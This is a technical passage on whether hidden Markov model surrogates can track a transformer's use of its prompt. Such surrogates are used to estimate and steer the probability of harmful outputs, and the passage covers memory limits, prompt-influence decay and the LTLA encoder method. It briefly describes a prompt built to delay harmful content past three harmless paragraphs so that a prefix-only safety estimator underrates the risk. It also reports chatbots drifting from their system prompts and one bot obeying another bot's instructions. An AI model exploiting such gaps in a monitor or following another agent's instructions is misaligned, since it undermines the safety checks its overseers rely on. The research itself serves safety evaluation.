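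Observed tokens can erase the prompt's effect even faster. Suppose one prompt leaves the belief in A, the polite state, at 0.9 and another leaves it at 0.1. The model then writes three courteous tokens, each five times as likely in A as in B. The forward algorithm raises the two beliefs to 0.972 and 0.945, shrinking the difference from 0.8 to less than 0.03. Three unobserved tokens would have left a difference of 0.41. If the transformer answers a request for abuse with a friendly opening, the HMM's belief soon becomes nearly the same as it would be after any other friendly text.

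### Remembering by doubling the states

An HMM can also retain information for a long time. If it stays in its current state with probability 0.999, a difference in belief is multiplied by 0.998 at each unobserved token, so 94% of it remains after 30 tokens. If the HMM can never switch states, the difference never shrinks, and Lin and Tegmark's theorem does not apply.

Each two-way feature of the prompt that an HMM tracks doubles the number of states it needs. Suppose an HMM uses 512 states to track its position in a sentence. To also record whether the prompt asked for English or French, it needs one copy of those states for each language, or 1,024 in total. Recording whether the request was hostile raises the total to 2,048, and a third yes-or-no feature raises it to 4,096. The HMM could instead use all 4,096 states to record twelve such features, but it would then have only one state for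 each combination and couldn't also distinguish a noun from a verb.

Ghahramani and Jordan pointed out that an ordinary HMM needs 2^30 states, about a billion, to represent 30 bits of history. They proposed HMMs with many small state variables in place of one large one, so that 30 binary variables could hold the same information. This helps with storage but less with exact sums, because the observed tokens make the variables dependent on each other, and an exact recursion must in general still go through all the combinations of their values.

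Doubling is the worst case and occurs when the features are independent. An HMM needs copies only for combinations that occur, and features of real prompts are often correlated. But details such as names and numbers are nearly independent, and a transformer can simply copy them from its prompt.

### How far dependence reaches in real text

Exponential forgetting is harmful because correlations in language decay more slowly. Lin and Tegmark found that the mutual information between two characters in Wikipedia, a French corpus and articles from Slate magazine falls roughly as a power law with the distance between them. Under a power law with exponent −1/2, for example, increasing the distance from 10 to 100 reduces the information by a factor of about three. The same increase reduces it by a factor of more than three million in the Markov process they plot for comparison.

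They explain the difference by nesting. Two distant words may belong to the same paragraph or chapter, and the path from one word up to that shared unit and down to the other grows only with the logarithm of the distance between them. If the information one word carries about the other shrinks exponentially with the length of this path, it shrinks as a power law with their distance in the text. They conclude that a Markov model, hidden or not, approximates natural language poorly.

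The evidence is weaker for surrogates than it seems. Much of the long-range information in the French corpus seems to come from poems, and much of that in Wikipedia from its markup. The theorem also describes behavior at large distances, but most surrogates predict at most a few dozen tokens ahead. An HMM with thousands of states has thousands of eigenvalues, and over that range a mixture of fast and slow exponential decays can look like a power law.

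*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic objection that pairs of symbols are the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a text is one randomly chosen token repeated forever. Any two of its tokens share as much information as possible, however far apart they are, yet an HMM can reproduce the text perfectly with one state per vocabulary token, if it never leaves the state it starts in. The relevant measure is how much a whole stretch of text reveals about the whole stretch that follows, which is also the quantity that log₂ h limits.

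One estimate of the information shared between two parts of a passage uses the probabilities that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B assigns to the second part with and without the first, and takes the average log-ratio. In books from before 1919 and in Wikipedia, the shared information grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens. The fitted exponents for unequal splits range from about 0.6 to 0.83. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, these curves give roughly 500 nats, or about 700 bits. An HMM would need some 10^211 states to carry that much, compared with Lin and Tegmark's figure of about 10^78 atoms in the observable universe.

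Any model with a fixed-size memory must therefore fall behind once the text is long enough. Chen and colleagues prove this with much the same argument as the three steps above. Transformers avoid this because their memory grows with the text. GPT-2 Large, for example, stores 92,160 numbers for every token it has read.

Chen and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 and Mamba models on 4,096-token stretches of old books. Mamba is a neural network that, like an HMM, passes a state of fixed size from token to token. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted the early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 did better on the later ones. Mamba's state is a large array of numbers that can hold far more than 12 or 15 bits, so an HMM should fall behind much sooner.

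Other work also finds long-range dependence in text. Claude Shannon's guessing games with human readers had suggested that about 100 characters of context were enough to predict the next character nearly as well as possible. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the measurement with language models and found that, in many kinds of text, predictions keep improving as the context grows to at least 10,000 characters. *A Refutation of Finite-State Language Models through Zipf's Law for Factual Knowledge* (Dębowski, 2021) argues that if texts keep revealing new independent facts about a fixed world, the information shared by past and future text grows without limit, which no model with finitely many states can match. Dębowski calls the argument hypothetical because it assumes that real texts behave this way.

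Most of these measurements concern long documents, but a surrogate typically looks only 32 tokens ahead. How much information a 32-token answer shares with its prompt depends on how much the transformer still uses the prompt as it writes. The 700 bits also include every name and phrase that recurs in a book, most of which are irrelevant to any given harm event.

An HMM can need more memory than the mutual information between prompt and answer suggests. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, cite a known result that for some pairs of past and future, the shortest sufficient summary of the past is exponentially longer than their mutual information. An HMM with 4,096 states may therefore have too few states even when the prompt and answer share fewer than 12 bits.

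### When a short memory is enough

However, the main result of Sharan and colleagues is that if the past and future of a sequence share I bits of information on average, the best predictor that uses only the last ℓ tokens has an average KL divergence of at most I/ℓ bits per token from the best predictor that uses all earlier tokens.

To see why, we can compare two predictors, one that has read the whole text so far and one that starts reading now. The first predicts better only when the next token depends on the distant past, and that token then reveals part of the distant past to the second predictor. There are only I bits to reveal, so the second predictor's total disadvantage over the next ℓ tokens is at most I.

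For text generated by an HMM with 4,096 states, I is at most 12 bits, so predictions from the last 120 tokens come within 0.1 bits per token of predictions from all the earlier text. This holds however slowly the HMM forgets. Sharan and colleagues illustrate it with an HMM that moves through a fixed cycle of states and repeats a long string of zeros and ones. The HMM never forgets its position in the cycle, but if the string looks random, a reader can work out that position from a short run of recent symbols.

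The guarantee is weaker for natural text, where I is much larger and grows with length. But *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) found that a language model can predict most tokens correctly and confidently from a small, local part of the context, even in government reports and book chapters. A surrogate that loses the information in its prompt can therefore still have a fairly good perplexity.

Sharan and colleagues see this partly as a problem with the measure. A model can achieve a low average error largely by guessing words like "a" and "the", without capturing any long-range dependence. Later work on transformers supports this. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), several groups found that perplexity on long texts does not track how well models understand them. Fang and colleagues found that it does when computed only on the tokens that depend on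 distant context.

Rare events that depend on the prompt are an extreme case. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 raises the probability of a harm event in the answer from one in a million to one half. The prompt and the event then share about 0.0007 bits of mutual information. A surrogate that misses only this dependence loses 0.0007 bits per answer, or about 0.00002 bits per token over 32 tokens, which is too small to notice in its perplexity.

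Twelve bits are therefore more than enough to encode this distinction. But using states for it adds almost nothing to the likelihood compared with using the same states to improve the HMM's predictions of common words in every text. Adding states makes it easier to keep such a distinction, but training will still tend to use most of the new states for something else.

### What more states cost

Each additional bit of capacity requires twice as many states. Computation per token grows with the square of the number of states, so it quadruples with each bit. Going from 12 bits to 15 multiplies the computation by 64.

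Zhang and colleagues reduce this computation with Monarch matrices, a kind of structured matrix first used to make neural networks more efficient. The h states can be arranged in a square grid, so that each has a row and a column. A dense matrix has a separate probability for a jump between each pair of states, while a Monarch matrix splits the jump into two moves. The row changes first, with probabilities that depend on the old row and column. Then the column changes, with probabilities that depend on the old column and the new row. Every state can still reach every other, but a step now takes 2h^(3/2) multiplications instead of h².

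With 262,144 states, that is 256 times fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' example training set-up, memory falls from 288 to 65 gigabytes. Each extra bit now multiplies the work by 2.8 instead of 4. The HMM is less flexible, since most dense matrices do not split in this way. With equal numbers of states, the dense version always fitted better, though the gap narrowed quickly as the models grew.

The savings allowed Zhang and colleagues to go from 2^15 states to 2^19, a sixteenfold increase that raises the information limit by only 4 bits, from 15 to 19. On text8, a standard sample of Wikipedia text, the additional states reduced the average loss from 1.69 to 1.57 bits per character. On a collection of a billion words, they lowered perplexity from 321 to 190, still far above the 40 or less of a neural diffusion model. These HMMs learned directly from human text. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues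 fitted HMMs to GPT-2 Large instead, the larger Monarch models did not do significantly better than smaller dense ones that needed the same computation.

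## How much does a transformer still use its prompt as it writes?

Losing the prompt makes a surrogate's predictions worse only to the extent that the language model still depends on the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a story in French in which the combination of a safe is 4071. A surrogate given only the story's first sentence can predict that more French will follow. But it can't predict the combination from that sentence, while the transformer can still look it up in the prompt.

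A prompt therefore influences later tokens by two routes. On the direct route, the transformer reads the prompt through attention, the mechanism by which each position in the text takes in information from earlier positions. On the text route, the prompt shapes the generated prefix, and the prefix shapes what follows. A prefix-only surrogate has only the text route. It cannot avoid losing the information that the prompt and the continuation share once the prefix is known:

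I(prompt; continuation | prefix) = average of log p(continuation | prompt, prefix) − average of log p(continuation | prefix)

This is the smallest average KL divergence from the language model that any predictor can reach by reading only the prefix. If it is zero, a predictor can match the language model without reading the prompt.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

Two prompts usually lead to different texts, so comparing what a model does after each would mix the prompt's direct effect with its effect through the text already written. Holding the text fixed separates the two. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026), for example, scores the same answer token by token under an original and an altered context and adds up the changes in log-probability.

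Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly the direct route fades. Xiang took pairs of prompts, put the same Wikipedia passage after both, and compared the transformer's activations at points along the passage, so any difference had to come from the prompts. The 400 pairs were made up of sentences that differed in one word, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. Xiang averaged the difference for each pair over eight passages, which leaves the part of the prompt's effect that doesn't depend on the text after it.

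This difference shrinks roughly as a power law, in proportion to t^(−α) after t tokens. A larger exponent α means faster forgetting. The models were Pythia, a family of research models with saved training checkpoints, and Qwen2.5:

| Model | First layer, untrained | First layer, trained | Last layer measured, untrained | Last layer measured, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
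| Pythia 1B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, the trained models have exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference at token 10 halves by token 32 and falls to about 6% by token 1,000. So the direct route fades slowly over the few dozen tokens that surrogates usually cover.

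How much the two prompts differ affects the size of the resulting difference but has little effect on how fast it shrinks. In the last measured layer of the trained 160M model, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed by one word. The difference shrank more slowly for paraphrases, with an exponent of 0.59.

Averaging causes some of this decay. If the prompt's trace points in different directions after different passages, averaging partly cancels it, although the trace may still affect the model's output. Without this cancellation, the exponents in the deeper layers of the 160M model fall from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57. The decay also slowed late in the passages in both trained Qwen models.

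A more serious limitation is that the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so the prompts were of little use for predicting them. In a preliminary test, passages the model had generated from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human text. But all these models are small and none had been tuned to follow instructions, so the exponents may not hold for chat models.

### Why the direct route fades

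Xiang's explanation is that attention to the prompt is diluted as the text grows. If a token spreads its attention evenly over everything before it, a prompt of P tokens gets a share of P/(P + t) after t further tokens. For a 30-token prompt, that share is one half after 30 further tokens and 3% after 1,000.

Relay slows this down. Activations at tokens after the prompt carry some information about it, and later tokens can get that information by attending to those activations instead of the prompt. Relay is still part of the direct route because it runs through activations, so a surrogate given only the tokens cannot use it.

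In the untrained 160M model, relay accounts for 97% of the difference that remains in the deep layers at the end of the passage. Training weakens relay within roughly the first billion tokens, which is why trained models forget faster than untrained ones.

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew longer, by enough to cancel the dilution. In the last measured layer of the trained 160M model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. The intervention also made the model worse at predicting text unrelated to the prompt, raising perplexity on the Wikipedia passages by 16%.

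Xiang also proves a bound. For a transformer with L layers and prompts of at most P tokens, the difference in the final activations after t shared tokens is at most

C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The constant C depends on the model's weights and depth but not on P or t. The proof requires attention scores to stay within a fixed range, which the design of most current transformers ensures. It also requires activations to stay away from zero where the model rescales them, which Xiang checked on sample texts. A similar bound holds for the model's next-token probabilities. Since t in the denominator eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, the direct effect of a fixed prompt on the next token must approach zero as t grows.

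Xiang warns that the bound is informative only when t is much larger than P · e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores that a token gives to earlier tokens. In the early layers of the trained 160M model, Δ is typically 17 or 18, which makes e^Δ more than ten million. For a 30-token prompt, the bound therefore becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens. Pythia's context window is 2,048 tokens, so the theorem neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them.

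Even a useful bound of this kind would be little help with rare events. It limits how much an event's probability can differ between two prompts, but with a limit of 0.001, the event could still be impossible after one prompt and have a probability of 0.001 after the other. The bounds for single tokens also add up over a continuation, and their sum grows without limit as the continuation gets longer.

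### What remains in the text

In ordinary use the model writes its own text, which can retain traces of the prompt. Xiang let small Qwen and Pythia models write freely from pairs of prompts, 32 times per prompt, and trained a simple classifier to tell from a short window of the text which of the two prompts had produced it. The classifier's only input was how often each token occurred in the window.

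After 512 tokens, the language of the prompt could still be identified with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, where guessing would give 50%. A changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre could no longer be detected. But when a fixed passage followed the prompts, the trace of the prompt's language faded from the activations about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. Xiang concludes that the language survives because each new token follows text already written in that language.

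This result is encouraging for a prefix-only surrogate's handling of language, since almost every token reveals which language the text is in. Topic and tone may well behave similarly. But the classifier was weak, because it ignored word order and saw only 32 tokens for Qwen and 8 for Pythia, and the experiment used only three scenes. With a better classifier, or a larger model that stays on its subject, more of the prompt could probably be recovered from the text.

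The text route does not always keep the answer in one language, either. Xiang told the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. Only 31% of the answers were entirely in French, but moderately boosting the attention on the instruction raised the share to 94%. So the direct route can matter long after the instruction is obvious from the text.

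### From activations to probabilities

A surrogate has to match the language model's probabilities, which a change in activations may affect a lot or hardly at all. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, measured the probabilities directly. They had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B write 100 tokens of a poem about each of 1,089 animals or pairs of animals. They then recomputed the probability of every token in each poem, once after a reworded request for the poem and once after a request to rate it.

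On average, the reworded request changed the probability of a token by 0.010, and the rating request changed it by 0.034. The effect of the rating request was largest at the start, and the curve fitted to it falls from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth.

It is unclear whether the effect would eventually reach zero. Marklová and colleagues fitted the level at which it would settle for many pairs of prompts, and the estimates varied widely. They repeated the experiment with four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of them, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the rating prompt's effect stayed clearly above that of the rewordings throughout the 100 tokens.

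Both kinds of prompt named the same animal, so the experiment measures the effect of the requested task but not the topic. An average of absolute differences also barely reflects changes to rare tokens, such as slurs.

In this experiment the prompt's effect halves when distance grows tenfold, whereas an exponent of 0.6 would reduce it to a quarter. The models and texts also differ, but even if they were the same, there would be no reason to expect activations and probabilities to fade at the same rate.

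The same caution applies to the HMM, where the prompt's effect on the belief usually decays geometrically. Comparing that decay with Xiang's power law doesn't show how much longer the transformer uses its prompt. A difference between two beliefs affects the HMM's predictions only if the states involved have different backward values, and the effect of a difference between two activations depends on what the transformer's remaining layers do with it. A fair comparison would give both models the same prompts followed by the same text, and measure how much the probability of the same event changes in each.

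### Instruction drift

Earlier evidence that a prompt's influence can fade came from long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other. Each had its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, they also replaced the other bot's message with a test question and used a program to check whether the answer obeyed the instruction. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds, and the Llama bot began to follow the other bot's instructions.

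Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. In an attention head of Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt fell sharply from one reply to the next but stayed almost constant within each reply. A surrogate normally covers a single reply, over which evenly spread attention would have made that share decline steadily. Xiang objects that attention is a poor guide to influence, because trained models often give much of it to tokens that carry little information. A constant share of attention therefore doesn't prove that the prompt's influence is constant.

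Later results are mixed. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) lists several studies in which models obeyed instructions less as conversations grew longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared the predictions of several models with those of GPT-4.1 after each turn and found that the divergence fluctuated around a stable level. In the long coding sessions of *ContextEcho* (2026), drift was already present at the first of ten checkpoints and then declined slightly. The amount of drift also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Opus 5 drifted most, followed by Anthropic's Fable 5.1, while OpenAI's GPT-6 hardly drifted at all.

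A model that stops obeying an instruction can often still repeat it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes this gap in brainstorming conversations. To measure it, *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) splits a conversation into two branches at the same point. One branch continues with the next task, and the other asks the model to restate its constraint. The model can still access the information directly even when it has little effect on what the model is writing, and a single question can bring it back. A test with unrelated Wikipedia passages doesn't include such a question, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still recall the prompt when asked.

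### When recent text is not enough

The text route helps a surrogate only if the surrogate can use what the text contains, and the last few tokens do not always summarize the rest. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences and examined what determined their activations. When each token depended only on a hidden task and a fixed number of preceding tokens, up to ten, the task and those tokens together explained most of the variation in the activations, usually more than 90%.

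Then they scattered a balanced string of 20 brackets among random digits. To predict the next bracket, a model may need to know about one that opened much earlier. At such points, the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation, even when the string in use was known. The number of brackets still open, which seems the natural summary, left 58% to 84% unexplained, depending on the layer. The complete sequence of brackets so far left about 3% unexplained.

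A surrogate whose belief reflects only the last few tokens would fail here, even though the text contains everything it needs. An HMM with enough states could avoid this failure. Yan and colleagues made the comparison with 64 bracket strings, which have at most 1,280 different beginnings, so 4,096 states could distinguish them all. Ordinary text has far too many possible beginnings for that. A transformer may also store more in its activations than its predictions require, so the 3% does not prove that the next bracket depends on the complete sequence.

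### Early and late in an answer

A prefix-only surrogate performs worst before the first token, when there is no text to infer the prompt from and the transformer depends entirely on the prompt. As the answer grows, the text usually reveals more about the prompt and the transformer usually relies less on the prompt directly, so the surrogate's disadvantage should shrink.

For estimates of harm, however, the start of an answer often matters most, since the first few words may settle whether the model refuses or complies. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers that begin with "Sure" with probability 0.9 after one prompt and 0.001 after another, and that the prompts make no difference to the other 99 tokens once the first is fixed. Averaged over all 100 tokens, the change in the probability of "Sure" is 0.009 per token, which is less than Marklová and colleagues found for a mere rewording.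 Yet if "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer and nothing else does, a harmful answer is 900 times as likely after the first prompt. A prefix-only surrogate gives both prompts the same estimate until the answer begins. How many tokens it then needs to recognise a risky prompt has to be measured on the harm estimates themselves.

The surrogate can also go wrong late in an answer. When a model translates a document, the fiftieth sentence of the translation depends on the fiftieth sentence of the original, however much text lies between them. Averages hide such cases. In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021), text more than 2,000 tokens back barely improved the tested models' predictions on average, but it did help with tokens that they could only copy from there. The benefit may be more widespread in newer models. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant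 Text?* (2024), doubling the context length improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting, though many of these improvements may have been small.

A user can also deliberately write a prompt whose effect comes late in the output. If the prompt asks for three harmless paragraphs followed by instructions for making a weapon, a prefix-only surrogate assigns a rising probability to the rest being harmless as it processes those three paragraphs.

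## Can the hidden state be set from the prompt?

When a transformer generates its first token, its activations already hold a detailed summary of the prompt. A surrogate can compute its belief over hidden states from that summary instead of running the forward algorithm over the tokens. Yidou-Weng and colleagues introduced this approach in November 2025 as Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA).

In the sentence about the fired coach, replacing "coach" with "employee" barely changed a standard HMM's predictions. When GPT-2 Large's activations set the HMM's belief, the same replacement clearly changed the predictions, and "season" and "game" became more likely after "coach". The example illustrates the problem, but one hand-picked sentence can't show how large it is.

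The method changes one factor of the formula for the continuation:

q(continuation | context) = Σ_z q_enc(z | context) · q(continuation | z)

The encoder q_enc is a neural network that turns activations into a belief over the HMM's hidden states. The other factor comes from a single HMM that all contexts share. In an ordinary HMM, the forward algorithm computes this belief using the same transition and emission probabilities that later generate the continuation. But the exact sum over continuations only requires the part after z to be an HMM, so the part before z can be any function of the context that returns h probabilities adding up to 1.

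In the HMM with a polite state A and an abusive state B, the forbidden word appears within two tokens with probability 0.054 from A and 0.312 from B. Suppose a user asks for an insult. If a prefix-only surrogate's initial probabilities put 0.9 on A, its estimate before the answer begins is 0.080. An encoder that has learned to recognise such requests might put 0.95 on B, which raises the estimate to 0.299. Both estimates use the same backward values.

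### From activations to a belief

The simplest encoder is a single linear layer. GPT-2 Large represents each position in its last layer by a vector of 1,280 activations. LTLA takes the vector a at the last token of the context and computes

belief = softmax(W · a + c)

W has one row of weights for each hidden state and c is a vector of constants, so each state gets a score, which the softmax turns into a probability. GPT-2's weights stay frozen. With 4,096 states, the layer has about 5 million weights, while the HMM has about 220 million probabilities. GPT-2 already computes the activations to predict the next token, so the layer adds almost no work.

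There is independent evidence that a layer this simple can be enough. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-source language models prompts made of symbols that an HMM had generated, and tried to read the correct belief from the activations with a linear map. Across 40 HMMs, the best map for each combination of HMM and model explained 83% to 99% of the variance. The models' predictions also depended on the part of the activations that these maps picked out. However, ordinary prose, unlike these prompts, has no true hidden states to recover. The best layer to read from also varied from early to late, whereas LTLA reads only the last one.

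GPT-2's last vector is trained for predicting the next token, so it may lack information that matters ten tokens later. Yidou-Weng and colleagues therefore tried two larger encoders. The first keeps GPT-2 frozen and adds a small trainable block that lets the last position attend to the activations at every position in the context, so it could pick up a word that the last vector barely encodes. The second retrains all of GPT-2 together with the linear layer. This is the most flexible option, but the retrained network no longer gives GPT-2's original next-token probabilities, so a system that steers GPT-2 has to run both networks.

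In every version, the encoder and the HMM learn together. Each training example is a text cut into a context and a continuation, and training raises the log-probability that the combined model gives to the continuation. Write e(z) for the encoder's belief and r(z) for the same belief after the continuation is known:

r(z) = e(z) · q(continuation | z) / Σ_z′ e(z′) · q(continuation | z′)

The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the score of state z is r(z) − e(z). Suppose the encoder splits its probability evenly between A and B, and the continuation is ten times as probable from A. Then r(A) is 0.91 and e(A) is 0.5, so the derivative for A's score is 0.41 and training raises that score. The encoder learns to predict from the context which states will best explain the continuation. The HMM's own probabilities also adapt, so a state can come to represent a distinction that is present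 in the activations but that the HMM would not have learned alone. Training the encoder to copy the forward algorithm's state probabilities would not help, because the copy would be just as insensitive to the word "coach".

### One HMM step for every candidate token

To steer a language model, a surrogate must estimate how likely the event becomes after each possible next token. Appending each candidate to the context and running the transformer again would take a lot of computation. GPT-2 Large uses nearly all of its 774 million parameters for every token, so trying all 50,257 candidates takes about 39 trillion multiplications for each token of the answer.

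LTLA runs the encoder once, on the context without any candidate, and lets the HMM take the next step. It spreads the encoder's belief through the transition probabilities,

u(z) = Σ_z′ q_enc(z′ | context) · q(z | z′)

and then applies the forward algorithm's usual update to each candidate x:

q(event | context, x) = Σ_z u(z) · q(x | z) · q(event | z) / Σ_z u(z) · q(x | z)

A computer can evaluate both sums for the whole vocabulary at once as products of a vector and the emission matrix. With 4,096 states, this takes about 430 million multiplications for a simple event. Rerunning the transformer takes about 90,000 times as many.

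In the example, the encoder gives state B a probability of 0.95, which falls to 0.86 after the transition. A neutral candidate, equally probable in both states, leaves this at 0.86, and the estimated probability that the forbidden word appears in the two tokens after the candidate is 0.276. A courteous candidate, which A emits with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.01, lowers the probability of B to 0.55 and the estimate to 0.196.

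That second result shows the drawback of the shortcut. If the courteous candidate is "Certainly", choosing it after a request for an insult usually means that the model is about to comply, so the true probability of an insult should rise. The HMM captures only that the word is more common in polite texts. The encoder can correct the belief when it processes "Certainly" together with the request, but that happens after the candidate has been chosen. The coach and the employee raise the same problem. When the context ends at "they fired the", LTLA must compare the consequences of the two words using only their emission probabilities. Joint training may make the states better at this than those of a standard HMM, but the comparison doesn't use the transformer.

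It also means that LTLA has two beliefs for the same text, one from the HMM's update and one from rerunning the encoder, and the two may differ. This matters little for a steering system, but someone tracking an estimate of harm through an answer could see it jump just because the encoder's belief has replaced the HMM's.

The HMM itself also slows generation, although the linear layer adds almost no time. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Dang and colleagues found that guidance by an HMM without an encoder made generation 3.1 times slower with 1,024 hidden states and 10.2 times slower with 16,384.

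### Why the HMM stays fixed

A network that can predict a belief from the context could also predict a new HMM for every context, with its own transition and emission probabilities. The surrogate would still be tractable and far more flexible. Yidou-Weng and colleagues decided against this because of the backward values.

With a fixed HMM, computing the backward values for 32-token answers takes 32 rounds of the recursion, and the results can be reused for every prompt. For a three-state automaton and 4,096 hidden states, the stored table has about 390,000 numbers. If the HMM changes with every new token, the table has to be recomputed at each step, which takes 32 rounds at the start, then 31, then 30, and so on, or 528 rounds in all. For a 1,000-token answer, the fixed HMM needs about 500 times fewer rounds.

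In general, let n be the length of the answer, m the number of arrows in the automaton, τ the cost of one HMM step and s the cost of running the network once. The time for one answer then grows in proportion to

- n · (τ·m + s) for LTLA
- n · (n·τ·m + s) for an HMM predicted afresh at every token

Memory use would also grow, since a batch of 100 answers would need 100 different HMMs at a time. If the predicting network were a linear layer that turned 1,280 activations into all the probabilities of a 4,096-state HMM, it would have about 285 billion weights.

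The argument about time applies to steering, which needs a new estimate at every token. A safety test that makes only one estimate, before the answer begins, needs a single backward pass of 32 rounds per prompt. Querying a new HMM for each prompt would be fast enough for such a test, if a network could predict the HMM.

### How much the predictions improve

To measure the benefit, Yidou-Weng and colleagues sampled 10 million 32-token texts from GPT-2 Large without a prompt, and 10,000 more for testing. They cut each text at a random position and compared how well the surrogates predicted the continuation. They trained the standard HMMs for the same objective, the log-probability of the continuation, so the gap between the surrogates comes mainly from the encoder.

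The encoder consistently lowered perplexity across HMMs of different sizes. The improvement was larger for shorter continuations, as expected, since the first few tokens depend most on the context.

The larger gain on the first few tokens of the continuation shows that the encoder carries information about the context into the belief. But a user of the surrogate depends more on the smaller gains on later tokens, because the language model already gives the exact probability of every next token and a surrogate is useful only for predictions beyond the next token.

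Some fading of the encoder's advantage is inevitable, because the encoder sets the belief only once and the HMM's transitions then blur it. The test adds to this fading because each surrogate predicts the tenth token of a continuation using the previous nine, which let a standard HMM reduce the encoder's advantage. An estimate made before the answer starts cannot use those tokens, so the encoder's advantage on an event ten tokens away could be larger than the likelihoods suggest, though the transitions still limit it.

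The additional attention block and the fully retrained GPT-2 were both better encoders than the linear layer, with both dense and Monarch matrices. So a linear layer on the last activation vector does not give the HMM all the information it could use. Most of the experiments still use the linear layer by default because it takes much less compute.

### What a better belief cannot repair

A Monarch HMM with 16,384 hidden states was not significantly better than a dense HMM with 1,024 that needed similar computation. More states should let the belief carry more context, and the larger model can in principle pass on four more bits. Apparently the trained model made little use of those bits, or its less flexible transitions cancelled the benefit.

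A study of related models suggests that the problem lies in training. In *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, Shao and Liu (2026) trained hidden Chow-Liu trees, whose hidden variables form a tree instead of a chain, on small image crops. They measured how much information the two sides of a hidden variable shared. Each doubling of the number of states raises the limit on this information by one bit, but it raised the amount actually shared by only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, the limit is 11 bits, but the trained models reached only 3.6, even though a neural estimate put the dependence in the data at 8.4 bits or more. The numbers won't carry over to text because the study used images and trees instead of words and chains, but the pattern matches what happened with the Monarch HMMs.

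Shao and Liu also prove that states which start out identical stay identical under the usual training methods, so the result of training depends on how the states differ at the start. They could tell early in training which random starting points would lead to a better fit, including for HMMs.

Other attempts to help the states specialise have had mixed success. In 2025, Ivan Lee and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick recommended two techniques for training HMMs on text. One uses a neural network to produce the transition and emission probabilities. The other uses a larger neural model, at the start of training, to guide which state accounts for which piece of text. Yidou-Weng and colleagues combined the two to train an HMM on samples from GPT-2 Large and got worse results than with ordinary training. They found that the HMM was very sensitive to the optimiser's settings, and that with good settings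 it needed neither technique.

Even with a perfect belief about its hidden state, an HMM can only predict tokens using a weighted average of fixed token distributions, one for each state. This average can give a token more than half the probability only if at least one state does, and each state can do so for at most one token. An HMM with 4,096 states can therefore assign more than 50% probability to at most 4,096 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens across all contexts. That is enough for common words to have a state each, but not for most names and rare words. The HMM that Yidou-Weng and colleagues fitted to Qwen2-VL-2B avoids this particular limit because it has 152,100 states, more than the number of tokens in that model's vocabulary.

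*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this weakness from poor reading of the context by combining parts of HMMs and transformers. One hybrid reads the text with a small transformer but predicts with a weighted average of fixed distributions, much as LTLA does for a single token. Another keeps the HMM's forward algorithm but passes the logarithm of its belief through a linear layer and a softmax, as a transformer would. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, the second hybrid did about as well as a two-layer transformer. On a larger sample of Wikipedia, it did worse than the transformer but still better than the first hybrid.

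At these sizes, how the model turned its belief into a prediction mattered at least as much as how it read the text. But Zhao and colleagues used no more than 128 states on these texts, and the problem should be milder with thousands. LTLA can't simply adopt the better output method, a softmax over the belief's logarithm, because its backward recursion can compute exact sums only when each prediction is a weighted average over states.

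### Letting the context change more than the belief

Networks that predict a complete HMM for each context exist, but for a different purpose and on a much smaller scale. *Fast and Expressive Multi-Byte Prediction with Probabilistic Circuits* (Grivas, Loconte and colleagues, 2025) uses them to speed up language models that write one byte at a time. A faster draft model proposes the next 8 or 16 bytes at once, and the full model accepts or rejects them. A draft model that predicts each byte independently can mix up different answers. Asked for a capital of South Africa, it may combine the first letter of Cape Town with the rest of Pretoria and propose "Cretoria". An HMM avoids this because its hidden states make the bytes depend on one another.

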